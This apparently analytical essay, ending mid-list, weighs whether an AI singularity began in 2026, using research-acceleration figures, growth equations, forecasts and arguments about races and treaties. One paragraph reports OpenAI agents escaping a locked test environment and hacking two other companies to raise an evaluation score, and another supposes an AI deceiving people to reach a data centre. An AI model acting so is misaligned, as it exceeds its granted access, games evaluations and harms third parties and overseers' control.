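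Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a change in whom OpenAI's researchers credited with the ideas behind two successive models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited only people.

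El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that every major architectural advance of the previous three years had come from people. A year later, that generalization is not quite safe for new ideas, though two or three anecdotes from one company do not overturn it. OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but one of them had no confidence that this would last.

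### One model in many fields

The simpler argument sceptics used to make, that superhuman systems were narrow and general ones were mediocre, no longer holds in 2026. AlphaZero had supported it, because it needed a separate network for each of three board games.

In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography, which underlies some codes meant to withstand quantum computers. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) notes that all ten solutions came from one internal version of the company's next model, with proofs checked in Lean. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof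 of the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) recounts that in the same week a physicist published a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian using the same model took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808.

These results refute the 2025 prediction by Interconnects that AI would become more robust at many tasks without causing major changes in any field. They also count against treating language models as narrow systems. This is the central point of *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists advances in mathematics, biology and robotics and says most come from the same underlying frontier model. His biology examples are new drug candidates and viruses designed from scratch. The viruses are a doubtful example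 of generality, because the best-known ones, made by researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford in 2025, came from a specialized model trained on genomes.

It is harder to say whether the results overcome the correlation obstacle. They show that many abilities have risen together in one system, but developers trained that system on text from every field and then rewarded it for success at many kinds of task. The abilities may have risen together because people worked on all of them. The correlation obstacle concerns a different case, in which one ability improves itself and the others have to follow without separate effort.

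The best evidence that skill at one task brings skill at others comes from cybersecurity. Clark says that improvements in coding have made AI systems much better at both attacking and defending computers, and that the two kinds of progress are inseparable. But Interconnects argues that AI researchers solve the domains they focus on, "not really by accident", and that generalization happens only sometimes. Hacking is close to coding, so the gains in cybersecurity are weak evidence about more distant abilities. Nobody has shown, for example, that better coding makes a model better at diplomacy.

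The mathematical results also fit the pattern that loops work where checking is reliable. A computer can verify a proof in Lean however strangely it was reached. The attribution of the sketchbook is more interesting because no program can confirm it, but it is only one case.

### Always the first day at work

In The Conversation, Riemer and Peter wrote that AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Any child can learn from what happened yesterday, for example. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. An AI agent that spends a week learning its way around a project therefore keeps only what it has written down.

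Bostrom thinks this matters for the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his view that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He compares using today's systems to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

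This describes individual models well, but Good's loop does not require any individual to learn. In Chalmers's induction, each system creates a more intelligent one and need not change itself. Chalmers mentions evolution as an indirect example of less intelligent systems producing more intelligent ones, and an animal's genes do not improve during its life either.

Experience can also pass from one model to the next. Scientists usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed, while automated researchers record everything. Wen and colleagues point out that these records of dead ends could help train later models. Their agents had fixed weights but still built on each other's results for 800 hours, through a shared forum and a common store of code.

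Much of what an experienced researcher knows, such as when a result looks too good, is hard to put into written notes. Waiting for the next model also takes time, although the leading companies released one about every two months in 2026, according to figures that Shivam cites. Without continual learning, the loop can therefore still run, but its speed depends on the pace of training runs.

It may not last, either. Interconnects confidently predicted in 2025 that developers would solve continual training, and said it might already be feasible. It said the difficulty would be control, because a model that changes while people are using it leaves no time for the usual safety training. Fixed weights are partly a choice, since they let a company release the same model it tested.

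### What would show that the gap has closed

Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology investor who thinks the singularity has started, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who does not, agree on part of the test for it. Both told TechCentral they would accept a model that builds its own successor as proof. For Sidley, this means a next version of Claude that Claude designs and writes, with human oversight "only at the edges". In June 2026, Anthropic similarly defined recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. It added that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

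A system could pass this test with a successor that was better only at programming. To show that skill at particular tasks had become general superiority, the result would have to look more like this:

1. People give the system computing power and a broad aim, such as making a more capable model. They do not choose the research problem or write the score.
2. After the successor is finished, outside examiners pick fields that neither the system nor its developers used for practice or testing. Some of them have no automatic check, such as planning a year of laboratory work or settling a dispute between two real parties.
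3. The successor outperforms both its maker and the best people in nearly all of those fields.
4. It then builds a successor of its own that does the same.

In the 2026 experiments, people picked the problem and the measure each time, so the experiments fall short at the first step. The April methods also produced smaller gains on data that was less like the data they were developed on. The August methods carried over much better, but only from one set of safety tests to another.

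The test could also show large gains in programming and mathematics but none in fields where only people can judge the results. That would confirm the correlation obstacle, and the machine would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But programming and mathematics make up a large part of AI research, so the machine might still be able to keep improving AI.

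## Whether AI research by AI speeds up or levels off

When AI systems take over AI research, each software improvement effectively enlarges the workforce, because better systems do more research on the same chips. Each improvement also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones. Good emphasized the growing workforce, while Walsh and Thorstad emphasize the growing difficulty. Economists have an equation that weighs these effects against each other, and it reduces much of the dispute to the size of one number, r.

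### The equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from the usual equation for how research produces progress. Leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- R is research effort, whether by people or machines.
- λ (lambda) is the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the pace. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
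- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort brings half the pace once the software is twice as good.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, effort rises in step with the software, so A can replace R:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. Roughly, r is how many times the software doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

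In these three cases, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year:

| β | r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

The workforce doubles at each step in every row. In the top row, each doubling takes 41 percent more work than the last, but twice as many workers do it, so it takes only 71 percent as long. This growth is hyperbolic, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. The middle row shows exponential growth, and in the bottom row a thousandfold improvement takes a millennium.

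Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether AI research by AI would speed up or level off. A sceptic has to show that returns diminish steeply enough to push r below 1.

### Estimates of r

The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Research effort doubled a little more than four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times, which puts r at about 5, far above the threshold.

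This figure depends on counting transistors, which is a poor measure of intelligence. For AI software, researchers usually estimate how much less computing power a task takes each year and compare that with the growth in research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports one such analysis, in which Ho and Whitfill looked at three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty.

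The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 matters more than it may seem. With λ still at 1 and a first doubling of one year, the equation gives:

| r | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold | 8.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 3.2 years |

If r is 1.2, software would have to improve a millionfold, without r dropping below 1, before progress became ten times faster, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. An r of 1.9 would require only a 130-fold improvement. Chan and colleagues calculate that the tenfold speed-up would take about a year and a half, after which five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. The simple equation gives about the same result for an r of 1.5 if the first doubling takes four months, so the timing also depends on how fast progress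 is when automation becomes complete.

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because doing so implausibly implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His version therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, and improving it is like hiring more researchers of the same quality. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

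An explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and no new labour is added. Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and the smaller r determines whether an explosion happens.

| | Central estimate of r | 95 percent interval |
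|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli estimates capability from the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how many very long tasks AI research contains. That estimate may well be too high, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. He bases efficiency on earlier studies, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

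He then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities many times and got an explosion in 49 percent of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The 49 percent applies only to his model, which leaves out some ways in which chips could hold research back. It does show that the historical record leaves the question largely open, since both intervals include values below 1. Measuring efficiency progress better would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than better measurements of all his other inputs combined.

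### If nine-tenths of the work becomes instant

If AI did nine-tenths of a project's work instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. This is the arithmetic behind Thorstad's bottlenecks. Automating 99 percent would make the project a hundred times as fast, so the share of the work AI does matters more than how well AI does it.

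The rule assumes that a laboratory must do its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, it can do more of the automated tasks to reduce the need for those that people still do, for example by running a thousand experiments instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. Tadepalli's model allows for this with a measure of how easily one task replaces another. At the value he uses, 0.61, automating nine-tenths of the tasks raises the ceiling on research to about 370 times the human level. At zero, where no task can replace another, the ceiling is ten times the human level. The higher figure is a limit rather than a forecast, because reaching it would take a practically unlimited supply of automated labour.

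The bottleneck may be computing power rather than human labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers. But these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If a useful test has to be ten times as large, a laboratory can run only a tenth as many on the same hardware, regardless of how many researchers it has. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) for the possibility that computing power for experiments is a strong complement to research labour, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other, but he leaves this out of his own model.

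Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better research could improve the extrapolation. This may be the most important unknown in the dispute, because a laboratory with excellent returns to research labour might still spend most of its time waiting for chips, which could make r irrelevant.

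Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this limit by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method works where attempts can be checked quickly.

Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. When r is 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months, so sustaining that pace would soon require new models faster than a company can train them. Developers can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues do not know how far that can go.

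Luuk (2026) simulated this kind of delay in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The simulated agents choose which hypothesis to test next, and more intelligent agents choose better, but every test takes the same time. Suppose one agent spots the best idea nine times in ten, another spots it one time in ten, and both otherwise guess at random. If half of all ideas are good, the better agent makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is good, its advantage is about eightfold, and it can never exceed ninefold.

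In Luuk's simulation, even a researcher who always chose the best test needed 902 units of time in a physical field with slow tests, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. The ceiling of nine follows from his assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of test, and it is too strict because a clever researcher can also invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. The contrast between the fields is more useful, because AI research resembles both. It is largely digital, which favours fast iteration, but its most important tests are training runs, which are slow and expensive.

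### What the companies have counted

The leading companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic estimates Claude completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

Under the fixed-proportions rule, making 26 percent of the work instant would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.35. The 26 percent figure leaves out work that people do with AI's help, so it can understate AI's effect, but it can also overstate the effect if the work that Claude leads is less important than the rest. The share's increase within five months is more impressive than its level, but a share can't go above 100 percent, and the last tenth may be the hardest to automate.

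Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He accepts that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's output.

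If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each idea needs a fixed amount of both, even instant coding would only let them work through twice as many ideas and produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means something else changed. People may have got faster at the rest of the job, or they may now write much more code for each idea. One participant in the online discussion of Kwa's note described the second pattern, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues also disagree about his assumptions. His conclusion doesn't follow if AI-written code is longer or less useful than the code people used to write.

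Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate at which agents at OpenAI succeeded without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, 46 percent success at three hours would mean only 21 percent at six. The two October figures are closer together than that, so something other than task length, such as an unclear request or a tool that doesn't work, seems to cause many of the failures. The rise since March may also partly reflect changes in the tasks researchers give to agents.

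OpenAI's staff clearly value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large gain for a tool but far below the estimates from some other surveys.

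These figures don't measure the pace of progress, but one comparison in OpenAI's data comes closer. Since May, the agents' working time has risen elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

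So an elevenfold increase in agents' working time has come with progress that is about 17 percent faster. This comparison may understate the agents' effect, because most of the increase is so recent that its results may not have reached a finished model. The two indexes also cover different periods. Still, a sceptic would predict this pattern. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

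### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has changed more minds than any other evidence. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

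The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 1.4 figure matters because Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and a company that is catching up can improve quickly without any feedback loop.

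METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but other causes are possible. When three of four capability measures showed an acceleration in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed it to reasoning models, a new way of training and using language models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered whether an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores came from catching up or from an unusually large training run. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it measured, but it thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

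Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were true of all researchers and the pace of progress had only doubled, each doubling of their productivity would have raised it by about 21 percent. In the equation, λ would be about 0.28, and r could exceed 1 only if β were below 0.28.

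That would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but the polls were informal and people are poor judges of what they would have achieved without a tool. Recent gains may also not have shown up in models yet. The gap between 12 and 2 still suggests that something other than researchers' labour limits progress. METR's researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the following twelve months, but they were not confident in this assessment and changed their minds several times as they got more detailed information.

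Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic as saying the assessment "is missing too much", and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

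### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather use it without human researchers than use the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

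Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's figures if AI gets the credit for 80 percent of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Taking METR's range of 1.3 to 3 instead would give anything from 1.2 to 2.4. They then project forward in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
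| extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| extend the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| keep only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods behind the rows draw heavily on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The model's earlier forecast is another reason for caution. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August that their timelines had hardly changed, and even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. The last row of the table keeps only the few runs that happened to match November. If the model failed because something was missing from it, those runs may have matched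 for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations but reached no strong conclusion.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. That is closer than most sceptics of the scenario would have expected, but it gives no direct evidence about the period when AI does most of the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is hardly complacent about AI, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

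### Sixteen minutes

Naam thinks forecasts of this kind rely on the wrong data. At an 80 percent success rate, agents can complete real research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths based on the capability index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

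A fixed gap would only cause a delay of less than two years, because a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because the horizon in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But this evidence covers only five months at one company, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where the acceleration seems to be greatest.

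OpenAI's 46 percent and Naam's sixteen minutes describe the same agents, and which figure is more relevant depends on the work. If a researcher can quickly check whether an agent has succeeded, a 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks saves a lot of time, but if checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, even 80 percent may be too low. Research includes both kinds of work, and work that is slow to check will make up a growing share of what is left for people.

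Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only growth in training compute, because spending also covers staff, experiments and running AI agents. But if the acceleration depends on ever larger budgets, software is not sustaining its own growth, and the acceleration will stop when budgets stop growing.

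### The observation that would decide it

METR's doubling doesn't reveal whether r is above 1. Handing research to AI adds a large workforce, and that speeds things up at first whatever the returns are. Suppose automation makes progress five times as fast on the day it is complete, with λ at 1 and the number of chips fixed. The pace, compared with the pace before automation, would then be:

| r | At once | After one doubling of software | After two | After three |
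|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

An observer on the first day would see the same fivefold jump in every row. Three doublings later, the top row shows an intelligence explosion, while the bottom row shows research moving more slowly than the old human pace. A rising share of automated work would also hide this difference at first, so research could accelerate rapidly in 2027 and still level off in 2029.

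The decisive measurement is how long each doubling of software efficiency takes at a company where AI already does nearly all the research, after correcting for any growth in its chips. If the doublings keep getting shorter over three or four rounds, Thorstad and Walsh are wrong to expect a slowdown in that range. If they get longer while the number of AI researchers keeps growing, the feedback loop Good described exists but is weakening. For outsiders to see this, companies would have to publish much more, including how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports on such indicators.

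Two partial signs should come sooner. The AI Futures Project and Naam disagree about 2027. If the project's forecasters are right about AI research, Naam's sixteen minutes should have become many hours or even days by the end of that year. The other sign is how companies use their own chips. Interconnects argued in 2025 that if a little more computing power brought extremely rapid progress, laboratories would put research far ahead of serving customers. A company that believes its r is well above 1 has a strong reason to move chips from paying users to its AI researchers.

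## Whether people could prevent it

Even if r is well above 1, AI research by AI would keep speeding up only as long as somebody runs it. Companies would have to keep buying chips, governments would have to let them, and the work would have to avoid any long interruption by war. Anyone who calls the singularity inevitable is therefore predicting human behavior as well as what machines can do.

### Disasters, shortages and changes of mind

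Chalmers divides defeaters, which he also calls *manifestation obstacles*, into situational and motivational ones. He assumes that anyone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A capable designer who builds nothing must therefore lack either favourable circumstances or enough motivation.

Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. Chalmers can't rule out a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress before AI arrives, or a disaster caused by AI systems. He is less worried about shortages of energy or money. But most disasters would only postpone a singularity. If a war destroyed every chip factory, the survivors would still have textbooks and would know that the machines had worked, so the war would prevent a singularity only if nobody ever rebuilt.

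Chalmers admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a lack of ability is blurry, but says this matters little for his purposes. It matters more for testing his prediction that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". If AI research stalls because experiments need more chips than anyone can make, a defender can call the shortage a defeater and keep the prediction, while a critic can say that the machines never had the ability.

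Motivational defeaters are obstacles to a singularity that come from disinclination or active prevention. Most people may turn against building AI as it gets closer, and governments may use legal, financial or military means to stop it. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because an AI+ worked out that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* likewise allows that future models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not make it safe.

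Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop a singularity, but he gives little argument for this. He seems to hold this view partly because he finds the other obstacles less serious. He also thinks it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Prinz summarizes Chalmers's view as being that AI++ is "likely, but not quite inevitable".

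### Why each company keeps going

Vinge's argument from competition applies even if nobody wants a singularity, as long as several rivals would each rather win than lose. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week one company holds back, the others can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So even if every company believes a slowdown would make AI safer, each may refuse to go first. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

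Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model for this situation. With invented numbers for how good each outcome is for one company, it looks like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is one point better off if it continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Understanding the problem doesn't help them, because each company's reasoning is already correct.

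States face a similar choice. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks. They agreed it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

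Even broad agreement might not prevent a singularity. Chalmers notes that a proponent can argue that a single AI+ is enough to make one inevitable if it greatly values building more intelligent systems. He thinks this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it and block the way to AI++. The argument also seems to require that the system can get access to a data centre, which even a machine better than any engineer would need. It would have to persuade, pay or deceive the people who run one, or break in.

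On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reports that they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident shows that AI systems can take computing access nobody gave them, but the agents were not trying to build a successor.

### When "inevitable" becomes a reason to race

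In the payoff table, the best outcome for a company is to be the only one that continues. That is doubtful if the winner might lose control of what it has built. Suppose this danger lowers the value of continuing alone from 4 to 2. A company now does best by pausing if its rival pauses, and by continuing if its rival continues. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Pausing is better whenever p is above one half.

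Game theorists call this an assurance game. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would continue even if it could see that its rival had shut down its chips. The difference matters to the claim of inevitability because, in an assurance game, a reliable way of checking on the rival could be enough to end the race.

Anthropic's essay describes the company as a player in the second game. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call to slow down was genuine, he told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic never has to keep its promise because some rival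 will always refuse. As long as no rival stops, Anthropic would act the same way whether or not its promise was sincere, so neither side can prove its case.

Predictions of inevitability can affect the outcome. A company that hears from all sides that nobody can stop AI will conclude that its rivals won't stop, which gives it a good reason to continue. Fisher and Severini (2025) make this point without game theory in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that the belief that AI will bring a transformation is enough to create pressure to be first. They would add a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers distinguished.

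Fisher and Severini argue more broadly against a kind of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. Vinge and Kurzweil held strong versions of this view, and Kurzweil called the singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini find the same assumption in later writers who avoid his language. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the coming technological future as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, explains the coming wave of technology by demand, costs and incentives, but Fisher and Severini read him as ultimately treating technology as a single giant force whose course is already determined.

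The singularity literature may have influenced even careful estimates. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and that people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to respond. If those experts got their expectations from the singularity literature, the surveys are not independent evidence for its claims.

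This criticism applies to anyone who presents a decision as a law of nature, but it does not show that people could decide otherwise. A traffic jam results from people's decisions to drive, yet no single driver can end it by going home. A city government can reduce traffic by charging a toll. The question for AI is whether anything has comparable power over companies in several countries.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the benefits are great. But feasibility depends partly on what the leading companies want, so a pause is harder to achieve if the head of one of them would not support it even if it were available.

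### Technologies that people gave up

Vinge's argument implies that no society gives up a technology with a large competitive advantage. There are cases of restraint to test it against:

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| splicing genes between organisms | in 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments | the work resumed under safety rules after a conference in 1975 |
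| battleships | in 1922 five naval powers agreed to cap their fleets | the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew |
| ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | the United States and the Soviet Union banned them in 1987 | they destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the United States left the treaty in 2019 |
| chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer | governments agreed in 1987 to limit them and later to phase them out | nearly all production ended |
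| cloning human beings | many countries banned it after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 | nobody is known to have done it |

The biologists' moratorium is the closest parallel to AI researchers asking for time. It worked quickly because the field was small, most of its money came from public grants, and hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. From the start, the scientists also wanted only to delay the work until they knew how to continue safely.

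Human cloning is a better example of people stopping, and the restraint has held for thirty years. But cloning people gives a country no military or commercial advantage. CFCs were profitable, so phasing them out is stronger evidence against Vinge. However, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and air measurements could reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Someone who wants a more capable AI system has no such substitute, and air measurements can't reveal a secret training run.

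The two arms treaties are the closest parallels to the rivalry between states. Both show that enemies can agree to do without a weapon they value, contrary to Vinge's argument, though neither treaty was permanent. The naval treaty also illustrates a problem Kaplan raised about limits on pretraining. It capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of smaller cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead.

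Anthropic cites the missile treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. The world also took decades to build the trust and the means of inspection for such treaties, and Anthropic does not think there is that much time now. However, a missile can sit in a silo for thirty years without attention, while frontier training needs continuous electricity, chips that few companies can make, and enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than what the computers in them are doing.

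On the whole, the record shows that people sometimes give up useful technologies. But it contains no case in which they permanently gave up one that was as valuable to rivals as AI is, had no substitute and was hard to inspect.

### Five steps at 80 percent

Three premises at 80 percent each gave Chalmers's conclusion a probability of about 51 percent, before any allowance for defeaters. The figure falls further as the list gets longer. A singularity might require that:

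1. AI systems become better than people at AI research.
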